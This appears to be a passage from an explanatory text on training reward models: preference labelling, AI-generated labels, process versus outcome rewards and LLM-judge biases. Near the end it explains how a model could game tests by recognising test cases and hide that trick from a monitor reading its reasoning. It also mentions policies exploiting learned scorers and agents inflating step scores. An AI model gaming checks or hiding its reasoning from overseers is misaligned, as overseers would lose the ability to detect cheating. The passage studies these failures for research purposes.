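The case for many standards is stronger for length, format and tone. These account for much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, and giving one person short answers doesn't harm anyone else. A single standard would also leave the low-income students without information they need. A developer could therefore personalise style while applying the same standards for facts and safety to everyone. Refusals are harder to classify as style or safety, because people disagree about what counts as a safety issue. In MultiPref, 20%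 of the pairs that labellers disagreed on involved two different ways of refusing.

### Changes in a labeller's state

All of these methods assume that a labeller's preferences stay the same during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that developers check this assumption. They suggest that labellers who spend long periods under stress or reading distressing material may start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to advice.

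Suppose strained labellers produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The share of labels favouring that response then rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Reinforcement learning can amplify this. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of producing the comforting response over the other rise by a factor of e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Agreement checks might also miss it, because labellers who share those conditions could agree with one another.

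The idea is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence from preference labellers, and their indirect evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They have planned a pilot with three versions of Tülu 3 and 200 prompts on subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary factual questions. The pilot would test whether software can reliably measure features such as early reassurance. It couldn't show that strained labellers caused those features, particularly since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3's new comparisons. A direct test would follow the same labellers as their exposure to distressing material builds up and compare their choices on similar prompts. That requires work records that developers and vendors rarely publish.

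## Choosing what people label, and letting models label the rest

Developers can get more from a labelling budget by asking people only about the pairs from which the reward model would learn most, and by having models label the rest. Either way, the result depends on fewer human judgements, so it matters more which pairs people see and what help they get.

### Asking about the right pairs

Suppose a reward model gives one email a 50% chance of beating another. A label then resolves 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. If the prediction is 95%, the uncertainty is much lower:

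−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

The push that a label gives each score in training is also larger for the even pair, where it is always 0.5, than for the lopsided one, where it averages 0.095. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) turns this into a rule called active selection, which allocates comparisons to each pair in proportion to the variance of its label, p(1 − p). A pair that splits people 50–50 gets about 2.8 times as many comparisons as one that splits them 90–10.

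However, a prediction of 50% can mean that the reward model hasn't seen enough similar pairs, or that the two emails are equally good. If they are equally good, people will pick between them at random, and the prediction will stay at 50% however many labels are added. A rule based only on uncertainty will keep choosing that pair. *JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which they can't. When aleatoric uncertainty dominates, collecting extra information about each example, such as whether the tenant wants a repair or a rent reduction, can help more than collecting more labels.

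One way to tell them apart is to train several reward models and see where they disagree, as *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes. Suppose four models all predict 50% for one pair of emails, while for another pair two predict 90% and two predict 10%. The average is 50% for both pairs, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A label for the first pair can't show which model is right, because they all make the same prediction. For the second pair, each model has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so a label should provide about 0.53 bits of information about which models to trust.

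Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used this idea at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of each pair, and the system selected the pair on which their predictions varied most for labeling. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000.

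Part of that tenfold saving came from updating both models after every 64 labels, while the standard method collected all its labels at the start. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, so they didn't reflect groups of people with different tastes. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the saving would reach a thousandfold at a million labels.

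The best pair to label also depends on what the developer is training. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 models answer each prompt, then compared rules for choosing two of the answers. An AI judge did the labelling. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a policy trained with DPO and a separate reward model, both scored from 0 to 1:

| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
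|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One small and one large model's answer, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than choosing at random, and a reward model of about the same quality. Pairs with a large gap gave a clearer training signal, and policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. This result conflicts less with Google DeepMind's than it appears to, because Asghari and colleagues collected labels on uncertain pairs to improve the reward model but trained the policy mostly on the responses that scored highest and lowest.

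Active selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that chose prompts with varied responses, then pairs of those responses with a large predicted gap. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, the rule won no more comparisons than random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs on the weakest model from collapsing. All the responses came from the policy, so the gaps were probably smaller than those between responses from 30 different models. The extra computing time would matter less if a person spent ten minutes on every label, but AI judges did the labelling here too.

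None of these three experiments collected new human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a robotics study that also relied mainly on synthetic labels, warns that crowd-sourced labels may mix several patterns of preference, which could be difficult to learn with its methods. The evidence for the savings is therefore strongest when labels come from a single, consistent source.

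### Labels from written principles

A developer can also send the difficult pairs to a stronger model, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) does during training. Using models as labellers goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic replaced human labels about harmfulness with a model's judgements based on a short list of written principles. Suppose a tenant asks how to get into their landlord's email account:

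1. Response. A model trained to be helpful explains how to guess the answers to security questions.
2. Critique. The developers' prompt asks the model what is wrong with its response under one of the principles. It writes that the response would help someone break into a private account.
3. Revision. The model rewrites the response, declining to help with the account and suggesting a written request for the documents. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
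4. Supervised fine-tuning. The developers train a model on the revised responses.
5. Comparison. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and another model uses a principle to choose between them. If it gives one response a probability of 80%, that becomes a soft label of 0.8.
6. Reinforcement learning. The developers train a reward model on these comparisons and use it to train the policy, as in ordinary RLHF.

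Anthropic made about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons this way, but people still supplied about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons and wrote the principles. A written principle is easier to inspect and change than the habits of a group of labellers, although the labels still depend on how the model interprets it.

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant. In a harmlessness test, 88% of the AI-trained policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained policy. These were short texts that a general reader could judge, so the results are weaker evidence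 about specialist work.

### Extending human judgements to millions of pairs

More recent evidence favours combining the two. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or responses written by models, and many of the existing labels were unreliable. Fewer than 20 people checked a small part of the data, and models extended their judgements to the rest:

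1. Models described each pair in the first pool. They recorded the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain, and they wrote a guideline for judging that pair.
2. People verified a sample, using search engines and AI assistants but making the final decision themselves. They also corrected the models' descriptions.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones.
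4. For each verified pair, a program searched the unverified pool for similar ones. It retrieved eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong response, and fewer if it had been right. A correct prediction at 60% led to four new pairs, and one at 95% to a single pair.
5. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers pooled their verdicts.
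6. Steps 2 to 5 ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs.
7. The remaining tens of millions got no human checks. The researchers kept a pair if its original label matched the prediction of a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, and also matched either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the language models' verdict.

The process kept 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Its choices matched a separate set of human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Adding the 14 million rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

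To isolate the value of human checking, Liu and colleagues ran the eight rounds again with models doing all the filtering:

| Data used for training | Starting score | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kept pairs, with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Kept pairs, models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Kept and reversed pairs, with human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Kept and reversed pairs, models only | 70.5 | 74.5 |

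The largest gap, 83.0 to 74.5, somewhat overstates the benefit because the human-guided version started 2.5 points ahead. The comparison on the kept pairs is cleaner because both versions started at 71.0. Human guidance added 4.8 points there. In a separate one-round test, filtering by models alone added 0.1 points and filtering by people added 2.3. Showing the models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with filtering without those examples.

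Stronger models might need less human help. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the latest reasoning models for fully automatic labelling at this scale. When they pooled the verdicts of all their labelling models, including some that could search the web, the average score was 86.0, almost the same as the reward model's. The pool scored higher than the reward model on a test of factual and technical correctness (89.6 to 83.4) and slightly lower on a test of real users' preferences (75.7 to 77.3). Models and programs made most of the labels in these tests, so the scores may favour AI judges.

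The human work was small by the standards of a commercial contract. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. People prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to how people's preferences differ, which a single score already struggles to represent.

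### Correcting a model's bias with a few human labels

Skywork's method uses human labels to choose and guide model labels. Prediction-powered methods instead measure the model's average error on a small human-labelled sample and subtract it from the estimate based on the model's labels for the rest of the data.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two emails. An AI judge picks the longer email in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People and the judge then both label another 400 pairs, chosen at random. On these 400, the judge picks the longer email 72% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the preference for length by 14 points, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 14 = 56%.

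The developer could have used the 58% from the human labels alone, but the corrected figure is more precise. If the judge and the people disagree on 18% of pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 580 human labels instead of 400. The saving grows as the judge agrees with people on more individual pairs.

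The 400 pairs have to be a random sample. If people label only the pairs that are hardest for a reward model, the judge's errors on those pairs won't represent its errors elsewhere. A developer who uses active selection therefore needs a separate random sample for the correction.

The same calculation works during training, with gradients in place of percentages. It removes the judge's bias on average, but the small human sample adds noise that no number of extra model labels can remove. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. Their update adds three gradients with different weights:

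- a × the gradient from human labels
- b × the gradient from model labels on the pairs people haven't labelled
- (1 − a − b) × the gradient from model labels on the pairs people have labelled

When a = 1, the model's labels count only through the difference between the two groups of pairs, which averages zero, so the update has no bias. A lower value of a lets some bias through. With a very large supply of model labels, the best value is:

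a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the model's bias, S is the part of the variation in the human gradient that the model's labels can't predict, and n is the number of human labels. If B = 0.1 and S = 1, then a is 0.33 with 50 human labels and 0.91 with 1,000. The method relies on the model when human labels are scarce and corrects it more fully as more are collected. ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training because a developer doesn't know B or S in advance.

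Frankel and colleagues tested this on a reward model with original labels for 1% of the pairs (about 800). They simulated model labels for the rest by randomly reversing 20% of the original labels. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 70% for an earlier method that allows no bias and 64% for the original labels alone. Random mistakes are an easy case, though, because they don't favour any kind of response.

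They also tried real reward models as labellers, with original labels for 5% of the pairs. When the labeller agreed with the original labels 74% of the time, ABC-Align reached 78% accuracy, compared with 66% without model labels. But it reached 71% with an untrained labeller that agreed only half the time. That labeller's output contains no information about people's preferences, so part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps reducing the effect of noise in a small dataset.

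### Preference pairs without new judgements

Developers can also construct pairs so that the right label is known in advance. In the last row of the *ActiveUltraFeedback* table, for example, the larger model's answer always counts as better. This rule was the best for the DPO policy but far worse than random for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models.

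In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 expert-written legal questions, each with a passage that supports the answer. They made six sets of passages for each question and removed the supporting passage from three of the sets. When that passage is missing, the right response is to decline to answer. Four models responded to every version, and an AI judge labelled whether each response attempted an answer and whether it was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. The researchers used a fixed rule to turn those labels into preferences between pairs of responses and discarded ties, which left 1,220 of the 3,600 pairs.

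A reward model trained on constructed pairs can learn to pick the right response by its length without checking the passages, because refusals tend to be much shorter than answers. Franzone and colleagues added pairs with more balanced lengths, which substantially improved results on their legal test.

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new training examples without generating text. They take the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a response, compress it, add a little random noise and expand it again. With the original and four variations of each response, one human-labelled pair can become 25. Starting from 1,000 pairs, this gave better reward models than having language models write and label new responses, and it generated data 18 times faster. But every variation inherits the original label, so the method copies labellers' mistakes and adds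 no new opinions.

### When models help people judge

A model can help labellers rather than replace them, by pointing out flaws they might miss. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers had known errors to test for. The contractors then ranked the model's critiques. Reviewers preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those from unassisted people more than 60% of the time. CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

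Liu and colleagues measured how assisting the people who check training data affected that data. When people saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checking raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the models' descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. People and models made better labels together, which is consistent with the models' advantage on factual and technical questions.

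The same help makes labellers less independent. In Skywork's project, a model often marked a response as correct or incorrect before the person read it. Liu and colleagues later relabelled the verified pairs in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
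| Models with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The guided models did better than the unassisted people, but the comparison favoured the models. People had made the original labels with AI tools and guidelines drafted by models, so labellers who got the same help were more likely to match those labels. An unassisted person who disagreed with a label may have made a mistake or held an opinion that the guideline discouraged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines can miss minority preferences.

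Statistical correction also works less well when the judge's choices influence people's labels. In the email example, people picked the longer email 58% of the time and the judge picked it 72% of the time. If people had seen the judge's choices first and moved halfway towards them, they would have picked it 65% of the time. The measured bias would then be 7 points instead of 14, and the corrected estimate would be 63% instead of 56%. Labelling a random sample without AI help would reveal the problem, but collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't.

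## Scoring outcomes and individual reasoning steps

Nearly all the labels described so far apply to a whole response. In a long calculation, one mistake can make the final answer wrong, and a label of "wrong" doesn't show where the mistake is. So researchers have trained some reward models to score each step of a solution.

### Outcome models, process models and value functions

Suppose a tenant has no heating for 12 days of a 30-day month. The rent is £900 a month, and the landlord agrees to refund 40% of it for those days and to pay £15 for a hired heater. A language model works out what the landlord owes:

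1. The daily rent is 900/30 = £30.
2. Rent for 12 days is 12 × 30 = £360.
3. The refund is 40% of 360, which is £134.
4. Adding the heater gives 134 + 15 = £149.
5. The landlord owes £149.

Step 3 should give £144, so the right total is £159. Researchers could score this solution with any of three models, which are easy to confuse:

- An outcome reward model predicts whether the solution will prove correct. Its labels usually come from checking the final answer.
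- A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, given the steps before it.
- A value function predicts how much reward is still to come if the current policy carries on from this point. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value is the policy's chance of finishing correctly.

The first two typically use the same loss for each prediction:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

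Here p is the predicted probability of "correct", and y is 1 if the label is "correct" and 0 otherwise. Lambert describes the usual outcome model as giving every token of the solution the same label and averaging the loss over tokens. A process model makes one prediction at the end of each step, and its loss is the sum over labelled steps. The table shows both losses when each model always predicts 0.8. To keep the table short, it includes one outcome prediction per step instead of one per token. The values in the last column are invented.

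| Step | Outcome label | Outcome loss | Process label | Process loss | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.61 | None | None | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.61 | None | None | 0 |

The outcome loss lowers the scores of steps 1 and 2, although both are correct. Only other solutions that begin the same way and end correctly can raise those scores again. The process loss penalizes step 3, where the error is.

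Step 4 is awkward to label because its addition is right but its starting number is wrong. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) avoided the problem by using labels only up to the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) instead marked every step after it as incorrect.

A low value doesn't mean the last step was wrong. A sound first step on a very hard problem can have a value near zero, while the faulty step 3 has a value of 0.10 because the policy sometimes rechecks its arithmetic. Outcome models also make predictions partway through a solution, so they can look like value functions. Lambert explains that developers train an outcome model on a fixed set of labelled solutions, whereas they train a value function on the current policy's output and use it to judge whether a result was better or worse than expected. Some papers also use "outcome reward model" for an ordinary pairwise model trained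 on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

### 800,000 human step labels

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, labellers gave about 800,000 labels to individual steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process model, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that labelling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

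To test the reward models, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had each method pick one:

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common answer (majority vote) | 69.6% |

The process model scored a solution by multiplying together the predicted probabilities that each step was right, which gave the predicted chance that every step was right. This puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, and ten give 0.60.

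The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process model, and its solutions were not selected to favour convincing mistakes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label type. The researchers therefore used their large process model to label identical solutions for smaller reward models. Those trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. This was true even when the large model also supplied the outcome labels, which meant that many solutions with faulty reasoning were no longer labelled correct just because they reached the right answer. The large process model also did better than the outcome model on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%.

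These results come from 2023 models. Less than two years later, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained without step labels, solved 97.3% of the same 500 problems on a single try.

### Labelling steps automatically

Checking every step of a difficult proof or calculation takes an expert's time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the expert with repeated attempts to finish the solution:

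1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution written by a model.
2. Cut the solution off after one step.
3. Have a model continue from there several times.
4. Count how many continuations reach the right answer. The soft label is the share that do. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does.
5. Repeat for the other steps.

Suppose seven of eight continuations from step 2 of the heating problem reach £159. The soft label is 0.88 and the hard label is 1. From step 3, seven continuations carry the £134 forward and fail, but one recalculates 40% of 360 and reaches £159. The soft label is 0.13, but the hard label is again 1, so the faulty step counts as correct because one continuation happened to recover from it.

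More continuations make it more likely that at least one catches the mistake. If each has a 10% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. Wang, Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that reward models got worse as more of the continuations had to succeed for a step to be labelled correct. Hard problems may explain this. If the model has only a 5% chance of finishing from a sound step, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the step is labelled wrong even when a single success would have been enough. The underlying problem is that continuations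 estimate a value function, the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, while a process model trained on those estimates is supposed to judge whether the step itself is correct.

Zhang and colleagues used two tests to compare process models trained on three sources of labels. In the first, ProcessBench, the model must find the first mistake in a solution or confirm that there isn't one. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. In the second, the model picks the best of eight solutions.

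| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. Picking the best of eight counts only the final answer, so a process model is not penalized for overlooking a faulty step if the answer is right. None of the three beat a plain majority vote, which reached 66.2%. Keeping only the solutions where the judge and the continuations placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the data, gave better results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best of eight.

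Automatic labels helped in reinforcement learning at small scale. Wang, Li and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 28.6% to 33.0% by rewarding each reasoning step, compared with 31.3% using an outcome reward model.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with verifiable rewards for right answers and working code, and for putting the reasoning between the required markers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them:

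- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale.
- The policy learns to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computing and complicates the process.

The third reason applied to outcome reward models too, so DeepSeek used no neural reward model of either kind on reasoning tasks. The researchers also suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would stop the model from finding better ones.

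Checking only the final answer doesn't show which steps helped, but sampling many attempts can make up for that. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each question. If solutions that recheck their arithmetic are right 70% of the time and the others 50%, rechecking earns more reward on average, even though no step is labeled. Step scoring was therefore optional for problems with known answers, and it took substantial extra resources. DeepSeek still found process models good at reranking finished solutions and guiding a search. Its own attempt to use them in training failed, but it cautioned that this didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

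### Step scores for long tasks and proofs

A model learns much less from scores on its final answers when it rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent, a model that acts over many turns by searching or running programs, must take 100 actions to finish a task and gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can't recover from a mistake, it finishes 0.6% of its tasks. If it attempts a task 16 times, there is a 91% chance that every attempt fails, which leaves a method that learns by comparing attempts with no success to compare with the failures.

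*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found a widespread return to step-level signals for this reason. The survey under-represents the leading developers' unpublished work, so it is better evidence about published research than about those developers.

Labelling steps by continuation is usually impractical here. Eight continuations from every step of a 50-action attempt would take up to 9,800 further actions, and the environment would have to return to its earlier state each time. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the method unreliable, and infeasible for complex, long tasks. Recent work scores steps in other ways.

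One way to get step rewards is to derive them from the final outcome. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that PRIME, for example, trains its reward model on outcome labels alone and derives step rewards from that model. Such rewards may locate mistakes poorly, since two models trained by a closely related method scored only about 31 on ProcessBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *TRACE* (2026) rewarded individual turns in long web-style searches without using step labels or a strong judge, and its agents started improving earlier than with outcome rewards alone.

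*AttnSR* (2026) describes a method that uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, to estimate which steps mattered to the final response. The method traces attention backwards from that response, then rewards the steps that mattered if the result was better than a running average and penalises them if it was worse. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it improved results at every checkpoint and used 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. But a mistaken step can still earn a reward if the final response relied on it and the task succeeded, because attention measures only relevance.

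Other researchers check the steps directly:

- In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the process reward depends on whether intermediate results meet the task's explicit conditions and have support in the recorded evidence. A separate reward covers the final answer.
- In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation declares what type of input and output it allows, and a program checks that. Such a check would catch a step that returned a date instead of a sum of money, but not one that returned £134 instead of £144.
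- The process model in *LeanPRM* (2026) grades mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Its labels draw on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. Open-ended proofs are a natural use for step scoring, because they have no short final answer to compare with a known one.

Step scores can also guide training without being part of the reward. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses them only to choose which partial attempts the policy should continue more often, and bases the reward on the outcome alone.

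Chen and colleagues warn that the step signals researchers use to train agents may share assumptions about progress with the ones they use to evaluate them. If both count opening many web pages as progress, for example, an agent could learn to open useless pages and still score higher on the evaluation.

### Rewarding visible reasoning

Outcome-based training rewards a right answer however the model reached it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* argued that rewarding steps is safer, because it trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse and should keep that reasoning readable. The paper also found no loss in performance. However, it used its reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so it didn't test how training a policy against them affects reasoning.

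The objection is that a scorer of visible reasoning sees only text. Suppose a coding model passes its tests 60% of the time when it solves problems properly, and always passes when it writes code that merely recognises the test cases. A pass earns 1, and the scorer deducts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions this trick. The average rewards are:

- 0.6 for solving the problem properly
- 0 for using the trick and mentioning it
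- 1 for using the trick without mentioning it

Training would favour the last option. The reasoning would then look sound, and anyone reading it to detect cheating would lose their best clue.

The value of step rewards depends largely on whether the scorer can tell sound steps from those that only look sound. Zhang and colleagues tested this on solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning. The original Math-Shepherd model located the error in 14% of them, a model trained on PRM800K in 38%, and the researchers' best model in 58%. Even the best model would reward many bad steps. But outcome rewards would give all these solutions full reward, so an imperfect step scorer could still be an improvement until the policy learned to exploit it.

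Wang, Li and colleagues' results may hint at such exploitation. Before reinforcement learning, their process model was better than a majority vote at choosing solutions to competition problems (37.3% to 35.1%). After the policy had trained against the process model, that model was worse than the vote (41.1% to 42.3%). But an outcome model that the policy hadn't trained against also fell behind the vote. This fits the researchers' explanation that the reward models were too weak to judge the improved policy.

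When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to limit interference with the reasoning, but scored both the reasoning and the summary for harmlessness. The model could therefore raise its harmlessness score either by reasoning more safely or by not writing down the harmful parts. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

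For agents, developers can reduce the problem by scoring actions and intermediate results instead of prose. A search agent can write that it confirmed a date, but developers can check whether any of the recorded pages contained it. Using step scores only to decide which branches get more attempts also weakens the incentive to write for the scorer. It doesn't remove that incentive, because high-scoring branches supply more of the training data.

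## Reward models that reason before they judge

Scalar and process reward models score text without explaining the scores. A generative reward model, or judge, writes out its assessment before giving a verdict, so it can count words, check a calculation or compare a claim with the prompt.

Take the two emails to the landlord again, the polite one with no date (A) and the complete one with an empty threat (B).

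1. A program assembles one text from the judging instructions, the tenant's request and both emails. The instructions might put completeness above tone, or include a rubric.
2. The model writes an assessment. It might mention the missing date in A and the threat in B.
3. The model ends with a verdict in a fixed form, such as a letter or a number, which the program reads.

A judge can also assess one response on its own. *RewardDance* (2025) describes a version for image generators in which the judge predicts whether a picture meets a quality standard, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token "yes".

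### Biases and checks

Any capable chat model can act as a judge without further training, but it has its own biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured these with pairs of responses that deserved a tie. In some pairs, both responses had the same content, but one used headings and lists and the other plain prose. In others, one response was padded to nearly three times the length. A bias of 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer version, 0 means it had no preference, and a negative number means it favored the plain or shorter version.

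| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make a response easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. But two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

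The order of the responses had almost no effect, with a bias of at most 0.04, but Soumik tested this with two identical responses, which makes a tie the obvious answer. Order may matter more when the responses differ and the choice is close. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text still varied widely in how often they kept their verdict when the order changed, and that length swayed them even more.

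The usual check is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the emails the second time. If it picks email B both times, the program keeps that verdict. If it picks whichever email comes first, the program records a tie. This doubles the number of queries, and it doesn't correct for bias from length or formatting, because swapping the emails changes neither. Soumik combined swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance.

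Judges may also favour their own writing, but this is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, although its measures often disagreed. By one measure, a GPT judge called Terra marked its own answers down, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Two Qwen judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, but those answers were so weak that they still rarely won.

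Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. If a judge wrongly picks its own answer on 30% of difficult pairs, but also picks the wrong answer on 27% of equally difficult pairs written by other models, only 3 points can come from favouring itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applied this kind of correction to four earlier studies and found that uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though some bias remained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own.

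In reinforcement learning, all the responses to a prompt usually come from one policy. If the judge's bias affects all their scores equally, it cancels out. But a judge closely related to the policy may still give higher scores to the responses most typical of their shared style.

### Training a judge on human verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a judge from human verdicts alone, without written assessments to imitate:

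1. Take a pair of responses that people have labelled.
2. Have the model write several judgements of it, say eight.
3. Give each judgement a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Make the judgements with above-average rewards more probable, including the reasoning that led to the verdict.

If six of the eight match, the average reward is 0.75. Training then raises the probability of each of the six a little and lowers the probability of each of the two mistakes by more. If all eight match, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

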